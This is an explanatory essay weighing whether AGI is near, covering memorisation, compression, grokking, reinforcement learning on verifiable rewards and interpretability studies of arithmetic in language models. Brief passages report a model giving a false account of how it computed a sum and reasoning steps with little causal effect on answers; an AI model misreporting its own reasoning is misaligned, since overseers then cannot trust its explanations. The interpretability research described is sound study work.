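# Is AGI near? Memorisation, pattern prediction and the many specialised systems of the human brain

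## The argument that AGI is far off, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Researchers disagree about how near AGI is, with estimates ranging from already emerging to several decades away. Most of the current debate concerns language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by showing it examples and nudging the parameters until its outputs improve. In the largest stage of its training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing.

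Some people doubt that AGI is near because of how today's models work, rather than how they score on tests. They argue that these models mainly memorise and predict patterns, while the human brain combines many evolved problem-solving systems, so most of general intelligence has yet to be built. Others answer that much of human thinking is also pattern recognition and recall, so a machine that predicts patterns well may be much of the way to general intelligence.

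Both sides lean on a handful of terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | An AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do | One system that does the desk work of a lawyer, a chemist and a novelist about as well as they do |
| Language model | A neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text | Given "Good", it rates "morning" a likely continuation |
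| Token | The unit of text a language model reads and predicts, a word or part of one | "Unhelpful" might split into "un" and "helpful" |
| Memorisation | Storing information about particular training examples rather than about the process that produced them | A pupil knows 7 × 8 = 56 only as a line in a table |
| Generalisation | Success on cases that were not in the training data | A pupil who has never met 17 × 23 works out 391 |
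| Heuristic | A rule of thumb that works in many cases without guaranteeing the right answer | "To go south in Manhattan, follow the falling street numbers", which fails where the numbered streets end |
| Module | A part of a mind or network specialised for one kind of problem | Brain circuitry that handles faces and little else |

Definitions of AGI vary, and forecasts vary with them. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, requires the full range of human problem solving, including problems that arrive without a clear goal or a list of permitted moves. For example, Venice could respond to flooding by raising its buildings, putting barriers across the lagoon, or pressing for lower carbon emissions, and most of the work is deciding what the problem is. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, defines AGI as human-level ability to learn,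 reason and apply knowledge across all cognitive tasks, so a system that answered every examination question but could not learn a new job would not qualify.

### The case in four premises

Laid out in steps, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Current AI works by memorising and predicting patterns.
2. Human intelligence comes from many different systems, which evolved to solve different problems.
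3. AGI will likewise need an amalgamation of different algorithms.
4. Memorisation and prediction are a small part of that whole.

Therefore AGI is far off.

In April 2025 the columnist Christopher Mims brought the first premise to a wide readership in the Wall Street Journal with *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All*. He wrote that AI models simulate intelligence by learning an enormous number of rules of thumb and applying them selectively, whereas people and even animals build "world models", internal pictures of how things work that include cause and effect. He took the phrase "bag of heuristics" from Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, to describe many separate rules that together produce an answer without a single underlying procedure. His main example was a network that gave good directions around Manhattan until researchers closed a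 few streets. Mims used this account to explain why models are so large (they store the rules without compressing them), why they need so much data (they must be trained on every combination) and why they do badly outside their training.

The argument that AGI is far off draws on an older idea that the mind is made of many parts. Marvin Minsky told Life magazine in 1970 that a computer would match an average person within "three to eight years", but he later described the mind as a society of many simple agents. Evolutionary psychologists argued that natural selection gave the mind many specialised devices. Gary Marcus added a criticism of deep learning in 2022, writing in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* that it picks up patterns that are "superficial not conceptual" and that human-level AI was likely decades away.

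Sceptics can cite neuroscience to support the premise about the brain. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that mathematical and logical reasoning draw on a particular set of brain regions, the Multiple Demand network. *General Evolvable Brains*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, hypothesises that the human brain has an "extra large toolbox of mental modules" that connect in many different ways, and that human flexibility comes more from these connections than from any master design.

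Mims faults AI for being a patchwork, whereas he considers human understanding compact. But according to the four-premise argument, human intelligence is also a patchwork, so being one can hardly disqualify a machine. A sceptic can reply that the human patchwork contains a part that builds world models and that the artificial one lacks it. This is a narrower claim than Mims's, because it concerns one missing component rather than AI in general.

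The third premise needs the most support. Roitblat defends it by arguing that different kinds of problem call for different methods. One example is the problem of covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. A person could try arrangement after arrangement, or could notice that every domino covers one square of each colour and that the missing corners had the same colour, so no arrangement can work. Roitblat held in February 2025 that AI models cannot switch from the first sort of method to the second unless their designers build both in, and that general intelligence requires inventions nobody has yet made. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) similarly judged deep neural networks as a class to be poor candidates for AGI.

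Even if the brain contains many systems, an artificial mind needs counterparts to them only if it cannot gain the same abilities another way, and Roitblat himself allows that a machine need not solve problems the way people do. If it does need counterparts, engineers must design each one separately only if training does not produce them. The premise is usually stated without either condition.

### The reply from human thinking

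A plumber who hears a familiar knock in the pipes remembers what fixed it before, rather than deriving the cause from fluid mechanics. Much everyday thought seems to work this way. We recognise a situation and recall what worked. If so, a machine that does the same thing well, over most of what people have written down, is a large step towards AGI.

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) collects the evidence for this view and argues against David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. In 2025 they defined intelligence as doing "more with less", by which they meant carrying a few compact ideas from one field to the next by analogy, as the inverse square law covers both gravity and electric charge. They warned that "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" would not count as intelligence. Kilov replies that this standard would rule out most human thought.

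He cites an experiment that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour. Participants had first read a story about a general who splits his army and sends the parts down separate roads to converge on a fortress. In one version, the story was hidden in a memory task and participants got no hint that it was relevant, and 3 of 15 found the solution. In another, the experimenters told participants to use the story, and everyone found the solution.

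Expertise is narrow too. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. Radiologists did no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture. Expert bridge players had more trouble than beginners when researchers changed the rules. Kilov concludes that experts look flexible because they have learned a separate routine for each of the many variations they have met, and that AGI could likewise be an "archipelago of experts", a vast collection of isolated skills with no unifying principle.

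The tumour study supports Kilov less clearly than he suggests. People failed to notice that the story was relevant, which does show how much depends on recall. But once someone pointed it out, they applied the structure of a military problem to a medical one, which takes more than recall. Evidence that finished skills transfer badly also doesn't show how easily a person can start on a new one. Krakauer and his co-authors argue that people can take on a new task after minutes of spoken instruction, while other primates need laborious trial and error. Kilov also grants that real transfer happens, as with the inverse square law. This leaves him with a fairly strong claim about ordinary competence and a weaker one about learning.

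Kilov accepts much of Mims's description of the machine but denies that it marks a difference from people. Others dispute the description itself. A network can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" from little more than word counts, but *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that a sufficiently powerful learner with enough text ends up with a compressed model of the world that the text describes. Whether that is possible depends on what "pattern prediction" means.

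### Three senses of "pattern prediction"

The phrase can refer to the goal that developers train a network on, the mechanism the network learns, or the behaviour an observer sees. Much of the debate confuses these meanings. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the usual dismissals of language models: they just match patterns, rephrase the web, or retrieve entries from a massive look-up table. The look-up table is a claim about mechanism, and we can't infer it from the training goal.

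In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) joke that if language models are just next-token predictors, then people are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected only for reproduction. Their point is that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They concede that ancestral environments may have been richer than online text, so the comparison does not prove that prediction yields thought. They also point out that most contemporary models go through later training that rewards good answers, although prediction still takes the vast majority of the data and computing power.

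The way a language model adds two numbers shows the difference between its goal and its mechanism. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports how one of the company's models worked out 36 + 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. According to the paper, the model used neither a memorised table of sums nor the schoolbook method of adding columns and carrying, yet when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. The goal was next-word prediction, the mechanism was a two-track calculation, and the behaviour included a correct answer with a false account of its origin. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and the calculation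 it found could fairly be called either an algorithm or a pair of cooperating heuristics.

In a clearer example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a much smaller network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon scored 100% on those and did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

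The researchers then worked out the method. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, using w = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k. It adds the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks when c is the right sum. Using several values of k makes the waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. To check, Nanda and colleagues switched off the network's five key frequencies, and accuracy fell to chance. Switching off the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

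The general method developed gradually while the memorised answers were still in place, and accuracy jumped late in training, when a penalty on large parameters removed those answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a passage from rote memorisation to principled understanding. Whether or not "understanding" is the right word, the mechanism changed completely while the training goal stayed the same. The experiment shows that training on prediction can produce a general method. It doesn't show how often this happens in a large language model, since ordinary text, unlike this arithmetic, doesn't follow a single simple rule.

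A system's behaviour is also weak evidence of how it works. Roitblat calls it a fallacy to infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did, and he is plainly right about the pairs in the training set, because the memorising network and the calculating one gave identical answers to them. Unseen pairs are more informative, because a network that has only memorised answers has none stored for them. Reasoning models are language models trained further to write out intermediate steps before an answer, and those steps can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of such steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions.

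### Three senses of "small part"

The fourth premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that prediction and memory are a small share of the abilities that make up general intelligence, of the machinery behind those abilities, or of the work needed to get from early AI to AGI. Only the third reading bears directly on when AGI will arrive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brain contains a hundred distinct systems and that language models reproduce five. If those five do most of what writing, programming and answering questions require, the models might cover half of the brain's abilities with only 5% of its systems. The remaining work could still be small or very large, because the other ninety-five systems might emerge from the same training with different data, or each might need its own decade of research.

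Published estimates seldom distinguish between these. Roitblat rejects an estimate that AI has achieved 88% of the capabilities AGI requires, objecting that nobody has a quantitative way to measure the distance. Even if the figure were accurate, the last 12% of capabilities might take longer to achieve than the first 88%. His own accounting goes to the opposite extreme, listing seventeen things that people contribute to a model's success, including the training data, the network's layout, the choice of problems and the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of parameters. But human students do not design their own brains, write their textbooks or set their examinations either. The list is relevant to how independent a model is, but it does not measure how much remains to be invented.

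The number of components that AI systems lack may not show how much work remains before AGI. *Position*, for example, names explicit memory, which in people depends on a brain structure called the hippocampus, as the cornerstone that language models need on the way to AGI. Engineers might supply this one component next year or fail at it for thirty years.

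## What a network stores and what it learns when trained to predict text

Training starts with a vast body of text, which software cuts into tokens. The network takes in a stretch of them, such as "The capital of France is", and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −log2 p(correct token)

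If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. The loss would be 1 bit at a probability of 1/2, 10 bits at 1/1,024, and zero at 1. For every parameter, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The procedure includes nothing specific to geography, grammar or logic, so whatever the network learns about them, it learns because that helps it predict the next token.

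### Prediction as compression

The loss also measures how far a model can compress text. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and one wants to send the other a book. She needs to send only the information that the model's predictions don't supply. A technique called arithmetic coding does this using about −log2 p bits per token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If further training cuts the model's average loss on the book from 4 bits per token to 3, the compressed book shrinks by a quarter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) traces the link to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who observed in 1950 that more accurate models of English compress text into fewer bits.

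Their paper uses the example of a training text that contains a request for 2 to the power of 100, followed by the 31-digit answer. A network that guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit, or 103 bits in all. Storing the answer reduces that loss to almost zero, but only for this one power. A network that can multiply has almost no loss for any power, and it uses its parameters for one procedure instead of a long list of answers.

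Other text works the same way. A network can predict the record of a chess game more easily if it tracks the pieces, and a crime novel more easily if it tracks who had the key. Text contains traces of whatever produced it, so training a network to lower its prediction loss favours modelling that source.

But the reward doesn't guarantee that such a model will form. In a file of till receipts, one token in fifty might be the total. A network that has learned only which totals are common might have a loss of 6 bits on each total, while a network that adds up the items has a loss of zero. Learning to add would lower the average loss by just 0.12 bits per token, and training may find easier gains elsewhere, for instance in the spelling of brand names. Training also works by small adjustments, so it can miss a good method if the halfway stages don't lower the loss. And a network needs to model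 only what the receipts reveal about the shop.

### How much a network can store

It is hard to tell whether a model that recites a passage has memorised it, because the passage may be easy to predict. Morris and colleagues point out that a model asked to repeat "cat" a thousand times can do so without having memorised that text.

They therefore define memorisation by compression. They measure how many bits it takes to encode a passage from the training data using a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language, and how many it takes when the trained model is available as well. They call the saving unintended memorisation, meaning information about that particular passage. Whatever the model has learned about the process that produces such text counts as generalisation. Suppose a sentence takes 50 bits to encode with the reference model and 20 with the trained model.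 The trained model has then memorised 30 bits of it. If the sentence takes 60 bits with the trained model, that model has memorised none of it, because the reference model already encodes it in fewer.

To measure how much a network can store, the researchers trained small networks, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried exactly 11 bits. The networks stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Recording each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

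For the wider study, Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on ordinary web text. The models trained on web text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data than that, unintended memorisation fell and predictions on new text began to improve. The researchers suggest that a network with no room left for separate passages has to share information between them, and that this sharing leads to generalisation. They also gave models the first half of training passages and checked whether the models completed the second half word for word. Models trained on very small datasets always did. As the datasets grew, the success rate fell until it almost matched the rate for passages the model had never seen, so the remaining successes came from good prediction rather than storage.

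We can extrapolate to a model of realistic size, though nobody measured capacity directly at this scale. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits (about 3.6 GB), or roughly 0.002 bits per token of training text. Even if good general knowledge of language reduced the storage needed to 2 bits per token, a model that used its whole capacity for verbatim storage could hold only about a thousandth of the text. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on the same text, would have 0.24 bits per token, still far too little to store all of it verbatim.

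The exact capacity depends on the network and its training. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier estimated around 2 bits per parameter, and a 2026 study of very small networks found less than 1. Either figure would make the argument stronger. A more serious qualification is that Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their text. The web is full of duplicates, and a network can store a famous poem or a software licence that appears thousands of times in its training text. So a model can reproduce some texts perfectly while storing almost nothing specific about an average page.

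This rules out the idea that a language model is a look-up table of its training text. Mims's bag of heuristics is still possible, because millions of rules of thumb would easily fit into 3.6 GB. But his suggestion that models are large because they fail to compress is weaker, since they compress their training text enormously. We don't yet know how general the compressed contents are.

### When a network finds the rule

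The wrap-around addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed is an example of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in small networks learning this kind of arithmetic. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that it happens because two mechanisms compete inside the network. In their explanation, a memorising mechanism forms quickly but needs large parameters, while a general one forms slowly and produces the same answers with smaller parameters. Training penalises large parameters, so it eventually favours the general mechanism.

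In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied how this race depends on network size. They trained small networks on division in wrap-around arithmetic, showing them half of the possible pairs. When the numbers wrap around at 113, the answers to memorise amount to about 43,000 bits. The networks could store roughly 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them all.

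Some networks above that size generalised without any delay, even though they had room to memorise the examples first.

To explain this, Song and Ye measured how long a network took to master division on unseen pairs, and how long a network of the same size took to memorise an equal quantity of random answers. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising sped up more steeply with size. Smaller networks therefore found the rule before they could have memorised the answers, while larger ones memorised first and showed grokking. Song and Ye compared ten versions of the task, each wrapping around at a different prime number. Ranking the versions by the network size at which the two times were equal gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988), though the first size overestimated the second by about 48%.

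With more data, networks were less likely to memorise the examples before learning the rule. From their measurements on primes up to 139, Song and Ye predicted that beyond about 168 no network of any size would consistently memorise first. When they tested larger primes, five cases between 173 and 191 contradicted the prediction, but at 193, 197 and 199 no network size showed a delay in learning the rule in all ten repetitions.

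A network can generalise before it runs out of space. Song and Ye's networks did so because the rule was quicker to learn. Whether training on prediction produces memorisation or a rule seems to depend on how much data there is, how large the network is, and how easily training can reach the rule through small adjustments. Large language models are trained on far more text than they can store, which favours rules where the text has them. But Song and Ye studied division, which has a single short rule, and they had to recalibrate their predictions whenever they changed the training settings, so nobody can use these curves to tell whether a large model has learned, say, how contracts work.

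### Why good prediction needs memory as well

Some facts, such as the name of a village's only baker, can't be worked out from a rule or from other facts, so a network can predict them only if it has stored them.

Vitaly Feldman turned this observation into an argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). He considered data with a long tail, meaning data with many kinds of case that are each very rare but together are common. When a kind of case appears only once in the training data, a learner can't distinguish between a mistake, an outlier, and the only available example of something that will come up again. If it ignores all such examples, it will make errors on the kinds that recur. So a learner has to memorise single examples to reach the best possible accuracy, even though many will be useless.

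Suppose there are 100,000 rare topics, each the subject of one passage in a million, so together they make up 10% of all text. A learner trained on a million passages will, by chance, see about 37% of these topics exactly once. If it retains nothing it has seen only once, it will be unprepared for those topics in future, which make up about 3.7% of all text. If the learner already gets most things right, those topics could easily account for most of its remaining errors.

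Feldman's argument is about systems that label examples, such as by naming the species of a bird in a photograph, and it applies only loosely to text. It also depends on a long tail of rare cases, since a learner could do without memorising if nearly all cases belonged to a few common kinds. Still, it undermines the habit of treating memorisation as a sign of failed learning. A doctor who remembers the one case of a rare disease she saw as a student is a better doctor for it. Sceptics need to show that a system memorises where it could have found a rule, which is much harder than showing that it memorises.

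### Rewarding correct answers

After the first stage of training, described so far, reasoning models go through a further stage with a different goal. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with tests. The model writes out a complete attempt, and the program returns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training raises the average reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

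The model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but training here no longer pushes those probabilities towards what a person would have written. The model earns the full reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, however strange or elegant its working.

In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at each problem and training compares them with one another. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

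advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though it most needs to learn from problems it fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call such sets of attempts "zero-advantage groups".

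This raises an obvious worry. If the model can learn only from attempts that succeed, perhaps it never learns anything it couldn't already do.

### Does the reward add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

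pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem only 1% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, is about 92%. Pass@1 shows how reliable a model is, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of what it can solve given many attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems involving pictures. The trained models did better on the first try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while the share solved at least once in 256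 tries fell.

The original models might have been guessing, so the researchers read through the working on the hardest problems. In one set of 25 such problems, the original model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so it could have written them itself. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models better at choosing among solutions they could already produce, an account now known as sharpening.

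Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for sharpening inside a one-billion-parameter model by examining 13 copies saved during reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. They planted errors in worked solutions and trained simple detectors to spot them from the network's internal activity. The detectors worked about equally well on every copy, scoring between 0.798 and 0.840 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The clearest internal change appeared at the final answer. These results fit the sharpening account, but the test is narrow. First-try accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there wasn't much improvement to explain, and a network could get better at planning a solution without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

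In this experiment, pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, although the work of Yue and colleagues suggested it would fall. The rise amounts to about three more problems out of 128, so it is weak evidence either way.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) claims to settle the matter with a theorem. The paper treats a model as a fixed set of strategies, each with some probability of being chosen. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, making one more likely must make some problem harder to solve. Under a further assumption about which problems become harder, the original model always overtakes the trained one given enough attempts.

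The mathematics helps explain the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. It can't show that reinforcement learning never creates new strategies, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start. Liu also shows that the result fails if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, since a model can then move towards it without doing worse on any problem.

#### Gains that the average hides

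*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 is a poor test of whether a model has learned something new. Once a model solves a problem in 1 of 8 attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so further practice on that problem can't improve the score. Most of the effort in standard training goes into such problems. This practice can still make the model's solutions more alike, which may stop it from solving other problems.

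Chen and colleagues followed individual problems through the training of a model with 7 billion parameters. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Most of the decline came late in training. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, the average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

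Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult tests. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't cancel it out by comparing the attempts with one another, so training made the failed solutions less likely and others more likely. Cai and colleagues' reasoning that a model should learn nothing from such problems applies to a different reward.

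I would be careful with the word "unsolvable" here, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

In that case, the model could already solve the problem, but only rarely. The opposing argument has the same difficulty. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, so "the model could already do it" means little without a limit on the number of tries.

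#### New abilities from old parts

Cai and colleagues found a way to extend this limit. In each round of training, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the missing ideas came from the teacher, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can gain new reasoning patterns by imitating a stronger one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also argues that extending a model's reach takes something extra, such as a teacher, a search procedure or tools.

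Reinforcement learning might also create abilities by combining skills that a model already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had practised on, including some whose solutions had a structure they had not seen in training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that models learned to combine skills in this way once they had mastered each skill separately.

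Other experiments found tighter limits. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve three- to five-part problems through reinforcement learning, while models that had only the separate skills didn't improve at all. *OMEGA* (2025) found that practising two mathematical skills separately rarely helped with problems that needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills too, but training on separate skills may not be enough for the combination.

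*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers the most plausible explanation of why some studies find that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's existing abilities while others find that it adds new ones. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning let a model solve problems it previously couldn't solve in 128 attempts only when the first stage of training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Standard mathematics and programming tests don't meet the first condition, because the web is full of such problems. That would explain why studies using those tests find sharpening, while studies using invented tasks find new abilities.

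The distinction also matters less in long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "Multiplicative Barrier", in which the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a fifty-step task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 8% of the time. Training that only makes the individual steps more reliable can therefore make a previously impractical task possible.

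### How far the first premise fits the systems of 2026

The claim that current AI works by memorising and predicting patterns describes the first stage of training fairly well, as long as "predicting" means the goal of that training. It no longer describes the whole process, because reasoning models are also trained on whether their answers are right. Models do memorise many facts and some frequently repeated texts, but they can't memorise most of their training text.

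It is unclear how much the later stage adds in the largest systems. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, while Chen and colleagues and Cai and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion. Longer training on more varied tasks might produce more new strategies, as it did for programs that learned Go by playing, or it might run into the same limits.

Neither answer helps the sceptic much. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, today's systems do more than memorise and predict. If it only sharpens existing ones, networks that had learned mostly by predicting text could already solve competition mathematics, however unreliably, and prediction accounts for more of intelligence than the fourth premise allows. A sceptic can still argue that those abilities are a patchwork of narrow rules that happen to cover the tests. Testing that claim requires looking at what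 large models have learned.

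## Rules of thumb inside language models

Mims borrowed his description of today's AI as a bag of heuristics from an argument that Melanie Mitchell makes more cautiously. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) contrasts a bag of heuristics with a world model, which she takes to be causal, abstract and easy to use. One example of a world model is an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system that shows where every planet will be when someone turns the handle. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the planets' positions, but it needed many extra circles. Mitchell suspects that language models are closer to Ptolemy's system. Researchers can test this on any network they have a copy of, because they can read any number inside it and change that number to see what happens.

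### How a language model subtracts

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, like the column method children learn, or recite answers from their training data. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and the answer, 158, is one more. The model therefore has to produce the whole answer in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any steps.

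The researchers used activation patching to find which components matter for the calculation. They ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved the activity of every component. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with the saved version, and measured how far the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose. A large change means the component matters for the calculation.

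The researchers identified a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on arithmetic problems. A few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Blocks of neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activity of every component outside it with that component's average over many problems. On a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component replaced this way scores 0, the circuit alone scored 0.96.

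In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) were enough. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and many plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, a certain remainder, or two equal numbers.

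Many neurons together produce the answer 158, and no single one identifies it. Suppose, to simplify, that just three rules apply. One boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and the third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 155, 168 and 178 each satisfy two of the rules, and only 158 satisfies all three. The real network adds up many such small boosts, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

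Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to sort the neurons by rule. It matched a neuron to a rule if the problems that most strongly activated the neuron overlapped enough with those the rule covers. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off the neurons for a given rule, a technique called ablation, lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other problems. The remaining rules still gave the right answer much of the time. In another of the models, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

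The researchers concluded that the models combine many memorised rules, rather than using a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They also found that a shortage of rules didn't cause Llama3-8B's wrong sums. Slightly more neurons applied to the failed problems than to the solved ones, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support. Some didn't respond to problems they should have covered. For example, a neuron that should respond whenever the first number is even might not respond to 226.

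Such a bag of rules is close to an algorithm. A rough size and the right remainders together identify a number exactly, so a complete and reliable set of these rules could do arithmetic by combining them, much as the small network for wrap-around addition combined several waves. Llama3-8B falls short because its rules have gaps. The researchers chose the rule types after looking at the plots, so their program could find only patterns that people recognise. They add that a model which reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

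The rules at least apply to more than one way of writing a problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A shared core of neurons served all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, the researchers copied the core's activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may simply have contained the answer, but the result suggests that a model that fails a word problem usually goes wrong before the arithmetic, perhaps in working out which numbers to combine.

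### An impossible map of Manhattan

The navigation network in Mims's article comes from a 2024 paper by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them, and trained networks to predict the next direction. The training data contained only the two end points and a list of moves such as "East" and "North", with no map. The city in the data has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street.

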